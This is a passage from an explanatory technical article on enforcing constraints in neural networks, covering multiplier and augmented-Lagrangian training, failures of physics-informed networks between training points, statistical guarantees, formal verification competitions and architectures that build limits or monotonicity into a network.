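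here with $\kappa = 5$. While the violation is shrinking, the extra term is negative and slows the rise of $\lambda$. The prediction then approaches the limit without swinging past it, although at step 30 it is still very slightly too high.

In control engineering, this is called a *PI controller*, which reacts to both the present error (the proportional part) and its running total (the integral part). Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, brought the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error. They pointed out that plain updates use only the running total, and set a new best result on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with safety costs. Sohrabi and colleagues tried several of the usual ways of speeding up gradient descent on a small classification problem with a known answer.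 All of them failed to reach the correct multipliers, while the damped update succeeded.

Not every study has found that damping helps. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between damped and plain updates, even after considerable tuning. On one simulated driving task, the damped method had a lower average safety cost (13.7 against 16.7), but its worst 1% of episodes had safety costs of at least 83, against 64 for the plain method. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) also estimates and compensates for outside disturbances, but its tests are also all in simulation.

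Learned multipliers have compared more favourably with fixed weights. In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024), a controller with a learned multiplier violated its temperature limits less often and by smaller amounts than versions with fixed multipliers.

### The augmented Lagrangian

An older method adds a squared term to the multiplier. For a rule $g \le \varepsilon$, the *augmented Lagrangian* is

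$$f + \frac{1}{2c}\Big[\max\big(0,\; \lambda + c\,(g - \varepsilon)\big)^2 - \lambda^2\Big],$$

where $c$ sets the strength of the squared term. The classic procedure alternates between two steps. It minimises this function with $\lambda$ held still, then replaces $\lambda$ with $\max(0, \lambda + c(g-\varepsilon))$.

In the small example with $c = 18$, $\lambda$ starts at 0, so the added term is the squared penalty with a weight of 9, and the minimum is at 10.2, as before. The multiplier then becomes $18 \times 0.2 = 3.6$. The next two minima are at 10.02 and 10.002, while $\lambda$ rises to 3.96 and then towards 4. A squared penalty on its own needed a weight of 99 to reach 10.02. The multiplier gives the added term a slope at the limit, where the slope of the squared penalty is zero. Dener and colleagues chose this remedy for their plasma simulation, and Sridhar and colleagues use it as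 a baseline for car and glucose models.

The squared term also fixes the cosine problem. At $x^* = \pi/6$ the ordinary Lagrangian has a curvature of −1.15, so $x^*$ is a local maximum. The squared term adds $c\cos^2 x^* = 0.75c$. Once $c$ exceeds about 1.54, the total curvature is positive and $x^*$ is a local minimum. In *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025) show that damped updates work for the same reason. For equality constraints, the two methods produce exactly the same sequence of network weights when $\kappa = c$. For upper limits the sequences differ, but the methods can settle at the same solutions. The match depends on taking one gradient step per multiplier update. With several steps per update, the damped method goes back to minimising the ordinary Lagrangian, and Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend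 the augmented version instead.

This explains why a multiplier method needs strong damping to solve the cosine problem, which is an awkward detail in the case against fixed weights. Ramirez and colleagues report that with strong damping the method works at every limit they tried, but with plain updates $x$ circles the solution or gets stuck at one end of the interval.

Neither method removes tuning entirely. If $c$ is too small, some solutions cannot be reached, and if it is too large, it slows gradient descent just as a very large penalty weight does. The smallest value that works depends on the solution, which is unknown at the start. *Achieving Constraints in Neural Networks* (Lavado, Soares and Micheletti, 2023) uses an earlier scheme that adapts $c$. After each pass through the data, the algorithm updates the multipliers if the violation has shrunk enough, and otherwise raises $c$.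 On image classification, this gave higher accuracy and smaller violations than fixed penalties. The constraints applied to the networks' weights, not their predictions, so the result is only indirect evidence that the scheme works for constraints on predictions.

Choosing $c$ is harder when there are several different kinds of constraint. Basir and Senocak (2023), in *An Adaptive Augmented Lagrangian Method*, trained networks to solve physical equations subject to boundary conditions, initial conditions and measurements. When all constraints shared one $c$, training stalled on the harder problems. A value that suited one constraint was too large or too small for another. They gave each constraint its own $c$, which shrinks when that constraint's recent violations are large and grows when they are small. To save memory, they also replaced the constraints at individual points with one constraint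 per type, applied to the average over those points.

### One grid of numbers, two methods

*Position* compares fixed and moving penalty weights most directly on a deliberately simple problem. The data are 400 points in a plane, split evenly between two classes that a straight line can separate. A linear classifier has to fit these labels while giving class 0 an average probability of at least 70%. Since only half the points belong to class 0, the constraint conflicts with accuracy.

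Ramirez and colleagues took 20 values, zero and 19 others from 0.0001 to 100. They used each one first as a fixed weight and then as a dual step size, and counted a run as successful if it ended within one percentage point of the target. A selection of the results:

| Value | Probability, fixed weight | Accuracy, fixed weight | Probability, moving weight | Accuracy, moving weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
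| 0.001 | 50.0% | 99.75% | 59.6% | 96.25% |
| 0.00215 | 50.0% | 99.75% | 69.96% | 84.25% |
| 1 | 54.2% | 99.5% | 70.0% | 84.25% |
| 2.15 | 75.0% | 74% | 70.0% | 84.25% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 50% | 70.0% | 84.25% |

None of the 20 fixed weights hit the target, while 15 of the 20 dual step sizes did. The other five step sizes were the smallest, and the multiplier rose too slowly to reach the target in 10,000 steps. Accuracy at the target was 84%. The nearest fixed weight met the constraint but pushed the probability further than necessary, which lowered accuracy to 74%.

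According to a footnote, a finer sweep might well find a fixed weight between 1 and 2.15 that works. The multiplier ended at 1.83 in nearly all the successful runs, which suggests trying weights near that value. The test shows only that a good fixed weight is much harder to find than a good dual step size, since any step size from 0.00215 to 100 gave practically the same answer. Five of the successful runs narrowly missed the limit, at 69.93% to 69.99%. That is close enough for most purposes, but a multiplier brings the violation towards zero without guaranteeing that it gets there.

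### Why constrained training disappointed in 2017

Márquez-Neila, Salzmann and Fua (2017), in *Imposing Hard Constraints on Deep Networks*, found that constrained training did not beat penalties, although they had expected it to. Their network predicted the three-dimensional positions of 17 joints from a photograph of a person walking. Six constraints required the body to be symmetrical. For example, the left and right forearms had to be the same length, as did the calves.

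At each step, Márquez-Neila and colleagues' algorithm replaced the constraints with linear approximations and computed a change in the weights that satisfied all the approximations at once. This meant solving a system of equations with millions of unknowns, which many researchers thought impractical, but a solver that never has to store the whole system made it possible. However, an ordinary squared penalty trained with Adam gave the best results. The best constrained version was slightly worse and still broke the constraints somewhat, even on the training images. A training step took 0.8 to 1.6 seconds with penalties and 3 to 103 seconds with constraints.

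They explain that six constraints per image were far too many to enforce together, so each step enforced only a small batch. The next step used a different batch and could undo what the previous one had achieved.

The constraints were also nearly identical to one another, which made the individual steps erratic. Suppose two weights $a$ and $b$ have to satisfy $a + b = 1$ and $a + 1.01b = 1.05$. At $a = b = 0.5$, the first equation holds and the second is off by 0.045. A move of about 0.03 would fix the second equation alone, but the only point that satisfies both is $a = -4$, $b = 5$, which is 6.4 away. In a network the true constraints are curved, so their straight-line approximations are unreliable that far away. The next batch brings a slightly different pair of equations and sends the weights somewhere else. With a penalty, the step is proportional to the violation, so a small violation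 causes only a small move.

To test this, Márquez-Neila and colleagues built an artificial problem with a million variables and 200 almost identical constraints, and used a random 20 of the constraints at each step. Penalties did much better than hard constraints and behaved more smoothly. Because the problem was designed to have near-identical constraints and random sampling, the result shows that these features can cause the trouble, but it doesn't rule out other causes in the pose network.

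The multiplier methods described above avoid the most computationally demanding part of the 2017 approach because they take ordinary gradient steps and never try to satisfy a whole batch of equations at once. In two timing tests, Ramirez and colleagues found that training with a multiplier took 5.2% and 1.6% longer than training with a fixed weight. Batches still cause a milder problem, since small ones give noisy estimates of the violation, which make the multiplier fluctuate instead of settling.

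### Limits on an average

With many inputs, it is simpler to use one multiplier for the average than one for each input. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) does this in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model towards responses that people prefer. The method aims to maximise helpfulness subject to a limit on harm. A second trained model gives each response a harm score, positive if the response is harmful and negative if it is harmless. Ideally no response would have a positive score, but that is hard to guarantee, so the method limits the average score and uses a multiplier to balance it against helpfulness.

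After three rounds, the share of harmful responses on their test prompts had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%. This drop can't be attributed to the multiplier alone, because each round also brought new human ratings and the later rounds added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Dai and colleagues better isolated the multiplier's effect in a separate comparison with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme weights sacrificed either helpfulness or safety, and the two moderate weights improved both, but by less than the multiplier did.

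A constraint on the average cost can still hold when some responses are harmful. If nine responses have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 5, the average is −0.4 and the constraint holds. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this "safety compensation" and proposes a constraint on every prompt instead. Averaging only the violations also prevents this cancellation, because violations are never negative and so average to zero only if every one is zero.

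### Choosing between a penalty and a constraint

Ramirez and colleagues accept that some aims have no natural threshold. Passengers prefer a smooth ride, for example, but no particular jolt makes a trajectory unacceptable. A penalty suits such a preference because a constraint would require an arbitrary threshold.

They are less persuaded by the convenience of a fixed weight. It gives a single loss that any standard training program can minimise, but they reply that training with a multiplier can use much the same program with little extra work. This reply somewhat favours their side, since they admit that damping adds its own settings and that constrained methods don't yet work reliably without tuning.

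Another defence of fixed penalty weights is that moderate tuning often produces a serviceable model. The recent glucose forecaster supports this, since raising its penalty weight tenfold hardly changed how often it predicted the direction of insulin's effect correctly. The counterargument, that an acceptable trade-off may not meet a requirement, seems right for the insulin rule. The forecaster's predictions moved in the right direction about 94% of the time, and its training included no threshold for judging whether that was enough.

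Constrained problems can also be hard to solve, with noisy estimates and training runs that oscillate or diverge. Ramirez and colleagues reply that a penalised loss is just as noisy and non-convex, and only shifts the difficulty to choosing the weight. They grant that a constraint met on the training data may fail on new inputs, a weakness that penalties share. *Learning Neural Feedback Linearization for Data-driven Systems via Augmented Lagrangian* (Lakshmi Priya and Schwung, 2026) also shares this weakness. It uses the augmented Lagrangian to train a model of an electric motor, and the controller derived from that model depends on structural conditions that are imposed only at the recorded data points.

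Their rule for choosing a method starts with whether the quantity is a preference or a requirement. Preferences get a penalty. A requirement should be enforced directly, for example through a special output layer, if the feasible set has a structure that makes this easy. Otherwise, they suggest classical solvers that use more information per step for small problems, and plain multiplier updates for large networks, with damping or the augmented Lagrangian if the updates oscillate. A fixed range for a generator's output or a glucose prediction has a simple structure, so by this rule an engineer would build the limit into the network and would not need a penalty weight.

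## Why can a constraint that holds on the training points fail elsewhere?

Penalties and constrained training both measure violations only at particular inputs, usually the training examples and sometimes a few extra ones, and neither acts directly between them. Suppose a rule requires some quantity $r(x)$ to be zero for every $x$ from 0 to 10, and training checks it at the eleven whole numbers. The function $r(x) = 5\sin(\pi x)$ passes every check, just as $r(x) = 0$ would, but it is off by 5 halfway between the points. A squared penalty at the eleven points is zero, and so is its gradient. In constrained training, the multipliers stop changing because there is no measured violation.

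Trained networks are often smooth enough that a rule that holds at many nearby points also holds between them. The best evidence on when this fails comes from physics-informed networks, which are trained with a penalty on the residual of a differential equation. Researchers can test them on equations with known solutions and see exactly where a network's predictions are wrong.

### A simple equation and three explanations

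A physics-informed network often trains without any recorded outcomes inside the region it has to predict. The equation, the starting state and the conditions at the edges determine the answer, and training evaluates the residual at a finite set of *collocation points*. Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, tried this on the convection equation, which describes something carried along at a constant speed $\beta$:

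$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + \beta \frac{\partial u}{\partial x} = 0.$$

If the starting pattern is $\sin x$, the solution is $\sin(x - \beta t)$, the same wave moving at speed $\beta$. The networks learned slow waves well, but at speeds of 20, 30 and 40 their relative errors were 75%, 90% and 96%. Predicting zero everywhere gives an error of 100%, so the network at speed 40 was only slightly better.

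The network was large enough to represent the correct solution. When Krishnapriyan and colleagues trained it on a slow wave first and then raised the speed in stages, reusing the weights each time, the three errors fell to 1%, 2% and 5%. They concluded that the penalty makes the loss hard to minimise. Their plots of the loss around the trained weights were smooth at a speed of 1 and much more irregular at high speeds. Reducing the penalty weight made the loss smoother, but the solutions no longer satisfied the equation.

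*Investigating and Mitigating Failure Modes in Physics-informed Neural Networks (PINNs)* (Basir, 2022) also attributes failure to optimisation. An untrained network's output is mostly noise, and differentiating noise amplifies it, so the first gradients point in poor directions. Basir's test equation has a solution that drops from 0.5 to −0.5 within about a millionth of a unit, and the network failed with both an ordinary penalty and constrained training. Basir's 2,048 evenly spaced points lie roughly 500 millionths of a unit apart, and none falls inside the drop. Sampling may therefore explain part of this failure, although Basir does not suggest it.

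In *FP64 is All You Need*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) offered a third explanation, that rounding can stop training too early. Networks usually train in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits. The standard optimiser for physics-informed networks, L-BFGS, stops when its steps fall below $10^{-7}$. Just above 1, neighbouring single-precision numbers are $1.19 \times 10^{-7}$ apart, so rounding can erase a step that would still have helped. Xu and colleagues took a network that had failed on the convection equation, switched it to double precision (about 16 digits) and continued training. The loss fell only slightly, without first rising, while the error dropped steeply. This is strong evidence against the idea that a barrier in the loss traps failed networks. In double precision, a plain network solved all four of the standard problem equations on a grid of $101 \times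 101$ points.

Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard (2026) add some indirect support in *Visualizing the Loss Landscapes of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*. They found losses that looked smooth and convex near the solution on two other physical problems. Neither problem was a fast-moving wave, so their result doesn't settle what happens in the convection case.

### Between the points

Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, examined the residual both at and between the collocation points. They trained a network on the convection equation at a speed of 50, using a grid of 400 points, then computed the loss at 10,000 random points. The training loss fell, but the test loss stayed high.

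The network had predicted zero over most of the region. Zero satisfies the convection equation exactly, but it doesn't match the starting wave. Somewhere near the start, the prediction has to change from the wave to zero, and this change breaks the equation. In that stretch, the residual dipped sharply at the collocation points, where it was measured during training, but was large between them, much like the sine function above.

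If this explanation is right, high precision should stop working when the points are too sparse. Andersen and Matsubara tested this on the wave equation, which describes a vibrating string. Training in double precision had succeeded with 10,201 points, but it failed with a $12 \times 12$ grid of 144 points. When they added a regulariser, training succeeded with the same 144 points and double precision.

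The regulariser penalises the gradient of the residual as well as its size. For the equation itself, the loss becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} r_k^2 + \frac{\lambda_r}{2}\,\|\nabla r\|^2,$$

where $r_k$ is the residual at point $k$, $\nabla r$ is its gradient in space and time, and $\lambda_r$ sets the strength. The starting and edge conditions get similar terms. In the sine example, the residual is zero at every whole number, but its slope there is about 15.7 in size, so the extra term would flatten it. The check still covers only a finite set of points. The function $5\sin^2(\pi x)$ has zero value and zero slope at every whole number and still reaches 5 in between.

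Ordinary weight decay also fixed the convection failure in single precision, though more slowly and with a higher final test loss. The loss already included the rule, and penalising large weights discouraged sharp bends between the training points.

The table gives the mean absolute error relative to the size of the true solution. The first two columns of results come from Xu and colleagues and the last from Andersen and Matsubara, who used a different network.

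| Equation | Single precision, 10,201 points | Double precision, 10,201 points | Double precision with regulariser (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convection | 69% | 0.6% | 0.0005% (400) |
| Reaction | 98% | 2.7% | 0.001% (256) |
| Wave | 27% | 0.8% | 0.04% (144) |
| Allen-Cahn | 97% | 1.6% | 0.01% (4,096) |

Andersen and Matsubara still attribute some failures to optimisation. Their main example is the Allen-Cahn equation, whose solution develops sharp boundaries. In single precision, the training and test losses stalled together, so the network was not fitting the training points at the expense of the space between them. Double precision fixed the stall without a regulariser. Late in the double-precision run, the test loss began to rise, which suggests that overfitting started once the optimisation problem was fixed.

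The title of their paper is probably too strong. Xu and colleagues fixed a failure on the convection equation by changing only the numerical precision, keeping the same 10,201 points, and overfitting doesn't readily explain that. But the regulariser worked on this equation in single precision, so a lack of digits can't be the whole explanation. Comparing the loss at the training points with the loss at fresh points helps tell the two problems apart. If both are high, optimisation has stalled, and if only the second is high, the network has overfitted. This comparison is easy to make because checking an equation requires no recorded outcomes.

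### What statistical theory promises

Fresh points show how one network behaves. Learning theory asks what a constraint met on a random sample implies for new inputs from the same source. Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, define the promise with two small numbers, a tolerance $\tau$ and a failure probability $\delta$. Given enough independent examples, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

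- If the constraint limits an average, the true average exceeds the limit by at most $\tau$.
- If the constraint limits each individual output, it holds for all but a share $\tau$ of inputs.

The number of examples that suffices is

$$N \ge C\,\frac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{\tau^2},$$

where $d$ measures how flexible the family of models is and $C$ is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. With $d = 200$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\tau = 0.01$, the fraction is about 2 million. Halving the tolerance quadruples it. Even then, the theorem allows violations on up to 1% of inputs, and it doesn't ensure that those violations are small.

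The theorem also assumes that training finds the best model that meets the constraints on the sample, which gradient descent may not do. Chamon and Ribeiro therefore also analyse a version with multipliers, and *AL-CoLe* (2025) extends this kind of guarantee to the augmented Lagrangian. In *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*, Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026) argue that the earlier guarantees for multiplier methods can leave a violation that no amount of data removes.

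In problems like the earlier cosine example, the multipliers determine only an average over several solutions, while training returns one of them. At a weight of 1, that example has two equally good minima, with sines of 0 and 1. Their average meets the limit of 0.5 exactly, but the second solution exceeds it by 0.5. Rahimi and colleagues identify conditions under which the leftover violation vanishes. Their proof covers kernel methods, a family of models easier to analyse than neural networks.

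Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, measured how well constraints enforced on training data hold on test data. One of their networks predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The constraint allows the share of actual reoffenders that the network flags in each of four groups to exceed the overall share by at most 5%. Without the constraint, the worst violation was 0.4 percentage points on the training data and 4.6 on the test data. Enforcing it on the training data eliminated the violation there but only reduced the test violation to 3.8 points.

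Their remedy is to train the network's weights on one part of the data and use the other part only to update the multipliers. Because there are few multipliers, they can overfit much less than the weights can. Splitting the data cut the test violation to 0.4 points but raised the error rate from 35.3% to 37.8%, partly because the weights were trained on only half the data. On another task, matching business listings, the split made almost no difference to the violation. The limits in these experiments also apply only to averages over groups.

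All of these promises also assume that there is no distribution shift.

### What 10,000 clean tests can rule out

A team can avoid most of this theory by testing the finished network on new inputs. Suppose it runs $n$ independent tests and finds no violation. If the true violation rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The largest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence makes this chance 5%:

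$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 10,000 clean tests, the violation rate could still be about 3 in 10,000.

An artificial pancreas that predicts every five minutes makes 288 predictions a day. At a rate of 3 violations in 10,000 predictions, each patient would have about one violation every 12 days, and 10,000 patients would have 864 a day between them. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the team cannot establish that from the tests. To rule out more than one violation per patient per year, the team would need about 315,000 clean tests.

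Independent readings are also hard to obtain. Ten thousand consecutive readings from one patient cover only 35 days, and each closely resembles the one before it, so they count for far fewer than 10,000 independent tests. The rule of three bounds how often violations occur, but not how large they are.

### Checking a whole region at once

*Formal verification* checks a constraint over a region of inputs instead of at individual test inputs. A verifier takes the range of each input and computes, layer by layer, a range that contains every possible output. If that range lies inside the feasible set, the constraint holds for every input in the region.

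Consider a tiny network with one input $x$ between 0 and 2, two hidden units and one output, which must not exceed 8:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\,x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\,x-1), \qquad y = 5 + 2h_1 - 2h_2.$$

In the first layer, $h_1$ lies between 0 and 2 and $h_2$ between 0 and 1. The output $y$ increases with $h_1$ and decreases with $h_2$, so it is at most $5 + 4 - 0 = 9$. This bound is above the limit, but it doesn't prove a violation, because no single input produces both $h_1 = 2$, which requires $x = 2$, and $h_2 = 0$, which requires $x$ to be at most 1.

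Splitting the region tightens the bound:

| Range of $x$ | Largest $h_1$ | Smallest $h_2$ | Upper bound on $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 8 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 8 |

The three pieces cover the whole region, so $y$ never exceeds 8. This is a proof, even though nobody has tested a single input.

The true maximum is 7, and proving a limit closer to 7 by this method takes more, smaller pieces. Better tools pass both ranges and formulas through the network. For $x$ between 1 and 2, both units are active, so $y = 5 + 2x - 2(x-1) = 7$ exactly, and no further splitting is necessary. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 and 2026 verification competitions, combines such linear bounds with systematic splitting. In a larger network, the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of units, so some questions remain unanswered.

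### From collision avoidance to power grids

The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft to prevent collisions. Each network has 300 units in six layers and uses five numbers describing the aircraft's situation to produce five scores. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that researchers check four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each, which makes 186 questions in total. The original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds per question. That limit keeps the whole set within six hours, so it doesn't show that tools can answer every question in time.

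The 2026 competition had 3,618 questions about networks for many uses. One group covers networks of up to 680,000 parameters that predict the state of a power grid. Verifiers have to show that, for loads close to a known one, any violations of the generator, voltage and line limits stay within a tolerance. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters, but its questions concern changes to particular images, in some cases to a single pixel. The designers of another set made their vision transformers shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. The size of a network is therefore a poor guide to what a verifier can prove unless the size of the input region and the type of layers are also known. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) called neural network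 verification an open problem, and the 2026 report repeats this.

Rules like the insulin rule compare two outputs of the same network, which the competition's standard format could not express directly until its new version in 2026. That year's questions include 50 about whether the outputs of ACAS Xu networks move in the right direction when an input changes.

A verifier can also be wrong. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. One set of questions contains hidden violations to catch tools that report false proofs. Rounding causes a subtler problem. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but a device computes with a limited number of digits, so their results can differ on whether a prediction close to a limit violates it. This rarely matters for a glucose prediction, and a small safety margin can cover it if the team also bounds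 the rounding error.

Some tools check a constraint without proving that it holds. SobolBox, a competition entry, estimates the range of outputs by sampling inputs and searching near the extremes. Ladner and colleagues' report describes its positive results as high-confidence but unsound, because inputs that the search did not check may violate the constraint.

### Training on counterexamples

When a verifier disproves a constraint, it usually returns a *counterexample*, an input that violates the constraint. Engineers can repair the network by adding the counterexample to the points at which training applies the penalty or the multiplier, then retraining and running the verifier again. They repeat this until the verifier proves that no violations remain in the region.

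The loop may take many rounds, each requiring another attempt at a proof, and it is not guaranteed to end. In the sine example, the first counterexamples might be the midpoints, such as $x = 0.5$. Retraining can bring the residual to zero there and still leave a violation at $x = 0.25$. Correcting one output can also make another violate the constraint, which is the constraint drift described earlier.

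Searching with gradients takes less computation. The algorithm, called *projected gradient descent*, computes how the violation changes with the input, moves the input in the direction that makes the violation worse, and pulls it back whenever it leaves the permitted region. The α,β-CROWN team used it to train the small vision transformers in the competition. It finds many violations quickly, but failing to find one doesn't prove that there are none. The competition includes hidden violations because this kind of search tends to miss them.

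Training can also penalise the verifier's bound instead of the violations at sampled inputs. In the tiny network above, the first bound was 9 and the limit was 8, so the penalty would be positive even though no output exceeds 7. Once training brings the bound down to 8, the limit holds for every input between 0 and 2, including those never sampled. But when the bound exceeds the limit and no output does, the penalty can make the network less accurate without making it safer. The α,β-CROWN team added a penalty of this type when training one of its two transformers, with a weight of 0.01.

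With all of these repairs, the guarantee comes from the final proof, which applies to one set of weights. If a hospital fine-tunes a verified glucose network on a new patient's records, it has to verify the network again.

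## How can a network's structure make a violation impossible?

With a built-in constraint, engineers can retrain a network without having to prove the constraint again, because no weight setting can produce a violation.

### Limits and shares

Upper and lower limits are the easiest constraints to build in. *Clipping* replaces a raw output $r$ with the nearest permitted value:

$$y = \min(\max(r,\, \text{low}),\, \text{high}).$$

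Clipping the output to between 60 and 200 leaves a raw output of 150 unchanged and turns 215 into 200. When the raw output is outside these limits, small changes in the weights don't change the clipped output, so its gradient is zero and gradient descent can't use it to adjust the weights.

A *scaled sigmoid* bends smoothly towards the limits instead. The sigmoid function $\sigma(r) = 1/(1+e^{-r})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the last step stretches that range to fit:

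$$y = \text{low} + \sigma(r)\,(\text{high} - \text{low}).$$

For a raw output of 0.8, the sigmoid is 0.690, so the prediction is $60 + 0.690 \times 140 \approx 156.6$. A raw output of 0 gives 130, and a raw output of 10 gives 199.99. Apart from rounding, the prediction never reaches either limit, so clipping is better for a quantity that is often exactly at its limit, such as the output of a generator that often runs at full power.

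*Softmax* does the same job for shares that must add up to one. It makes each raw output positive by taking its exponential, then divides by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}.$$

Suppose three generators have to supply 300 megawatts between them. Softmax turns raw outputs of 2, 1 and 0 into shares of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, or about 200, 73 and 27 megawatts. The total is 300 whatever the network's weights are, but softmax doesn't prevent a generator from being assigned more than its capacity.

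### Predicting some outputs and solving for the rest

Softmax only handles non-negative parts with a fixed total. *DC3* (Donti, Rolnick and Kolter, 2021) describes a more general way to enforce equations. If $n$ outputs must satisfy $k$ equations, the network predicts $n-k$ of them and a solver computes the rest. In the generator example, the network might predict 180 and 90 megawatts, which leaves 30 for the third generator.

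The equations that link voltages and power in a grid are too complicated to rearrange by hand, so Donti and colleagues solve them numerically. Training also needs to know how the solved outputs $s$ respond to the predicted ones $z$. If the equations are $h(z, s) = 0$, this response is

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial z} = -\left(\frac{\partial h}{\partial s}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial h}{\partial z}.$$

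The method assumes that the equations have a solution for whatever the network predicts, which isn't always true. Suppose two generators must supply 300 megawatts and either can be out of service. The equation is $a_1 g_1 + a_2 g_2 = 300$, where each $a$ is 1 if that generator is running and 0 if not. If the network predicts $g_1 = 180$ while the second generator is out of service, no value of $g_2$ can bring the total to 300, because $g_1$ has to be exactly 300. Predicting $g_2$ and solving for $g_1$ fails in the same way when the first generator is out, so no fixed choice of which variable to predict works for every input.

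Solving a nonlinear equation for one output given another can fail even when the input doesn't change. If two outputs must satisfy $z^2 + s^2 = 25$, a prediction of $z = 3$ allows both $s = 4$ and $s = -4$, while $z = 6$ allows no real solution. Near $z = 5$, the derivative of $s$ with respect to $z$ grows without limit, which makes training unstable.

The outputs calculated from the equations may also violate their own limits. If three generators must supply 300 megawatts in total, predictions of 180 and 150 for the first two leave −30 for the third. Donti and colleagues reduce such violations with further gradient steps that keep the equations satisfied. These steps are guaranteed to converge if the constraints are linear, but not in general. In practice the method stops after a set number of steps, so the network's structure guarantees only that the equations hold.

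### Why non-negative weights make a network monotone

Limits on a single output can't enforce the insulin rule, which compares two predictions. A function is *monotone* in an input if raising that input never lowers the output. A network is monotone in every input if all its weights are non-negative and its activation functions (the functions each unit applies to its weighted sum) never decrease.

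When an input rises, no weighted sum in the first layer can fall, because every weight is zero or positive. The activation functions never decrease as their inputs rise, so none of the second layer's inputs fall either, and the same argument applies to each later layer up to the output. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) gives this proof and makes each weight the square of a trainable number, which keeps the weights non-negative while letting training adjust those numbers without restriction.

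For the insulin rule, the network receives the dose with a minus sign, so a larger dose can only lower the prediction. No such rule applies to the glucose readings, so their first-layer weights can have either sign, as long as all later weights are non-negative.

This structure can't learn an effect that levels off if every activation is a ReLU, the function $\max(0, z)$. A ReLU is convex, meaning that its slope never decreases. Adding convex functions with non-negative weights gives another convex function, and so does applying a ReLU to one, so the whole network is convex, however large it is. If it predicts that the first 50 grams of carbohydrate raise glucose by 40 mg/dL, it has to predict that the next 50 grams raise it by at least 40 more.

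A convex function cannot closely fit some increasing data, such as the values 0, 5 and 6 at inputs 0, 1 and 2. Its value at 1 can be no higher than the average of its values at 0 and 2, which is 3 if it matches the data at those two inputs. Any convex function therefore misses at least one of the three values by 1 or more.

### How later monotone networks removed the limit

An early solution was the *min-max network*, which Sill introduced in 1997. The network takes the largest of several minima of rising linear functions and can approximate any monotone function, according to *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026). Taking a minimum lets the curve level off. For example, $\min(5x,\; x+4)$ equals 0, 5 and 6 at $x = 0$, 1 and 2.

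Another solution was to replace the ReLU with an activation that flattens at both ends, such as the sigmoid. Early theory required more hidden layers than inputs. *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (2022) reduced this to four layers in total for units that switch abruptly between two values. But gradients almost vanish where an activation is flat, which slows training. The output also stays within a fixed range, so the network can't follow a trend that continues beyond the training data.

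*Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto, 2025) proves that ReLUs are enough if the layers alternate between the ordinary form and its reflection, $-\max(0, -z) = \min(0, z)$. The ordinary ReLU is flat on the left and the reflected one is flat on the right. Together, they let four layers with non-negative weights match any monotone function at any finite set of points.

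They also prove that ordinary ReLUs suffice if all the weights are non-positive and the number of layers is even. The sign changes cancel in pairs, so the network's output still rises with its inputs. A ReLU between two layers of non-positive weights also acts as a reflected ReLU, which provides the alternation. Flipping the sign of every weight therefore lets a network that could learn only convex functions when its weights were non-negative learn any monotone function.

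In practice, Sartor and colleagues leave the weights unrestricted and let their signs select the activation. Each layer separates its weight matrix into a positive part $W^+$ and a negative part $W^-$ and computes

$$y = W^+ \max(0, x) + W^- \max(0, -x) + b.$$

The first term rises with $x$ because its weights are positive. The second term also rises with $x$ because its weights are negative and $\max(0, -x)$ falls as $x$ rises.

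On five standard datasets, this design matched or beat the other monotone methods. Its mean squared error in predicting cars' fuel economy was 7.34, compared with 10.31 for a network with non-negative weights and sigmoids. The best earlier method scored 7.44, a difference that could be random variation between runs. The clearest gain was on a small heart-disease dataset, where the design was 94% accurate and the next-best method was 90% accurate.

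*Size and depth of monotone neural networks* also shows that even when monotone networks can represent every monotone function, some functions need far more units in them than in unrestricted networks. In *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) extend the monotonicity guarantee to networks that learn a curve for each connection instead of a single weight, and report accuracy competitive with the best monotone methods.

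### Using monotonicity to check thousands of variables

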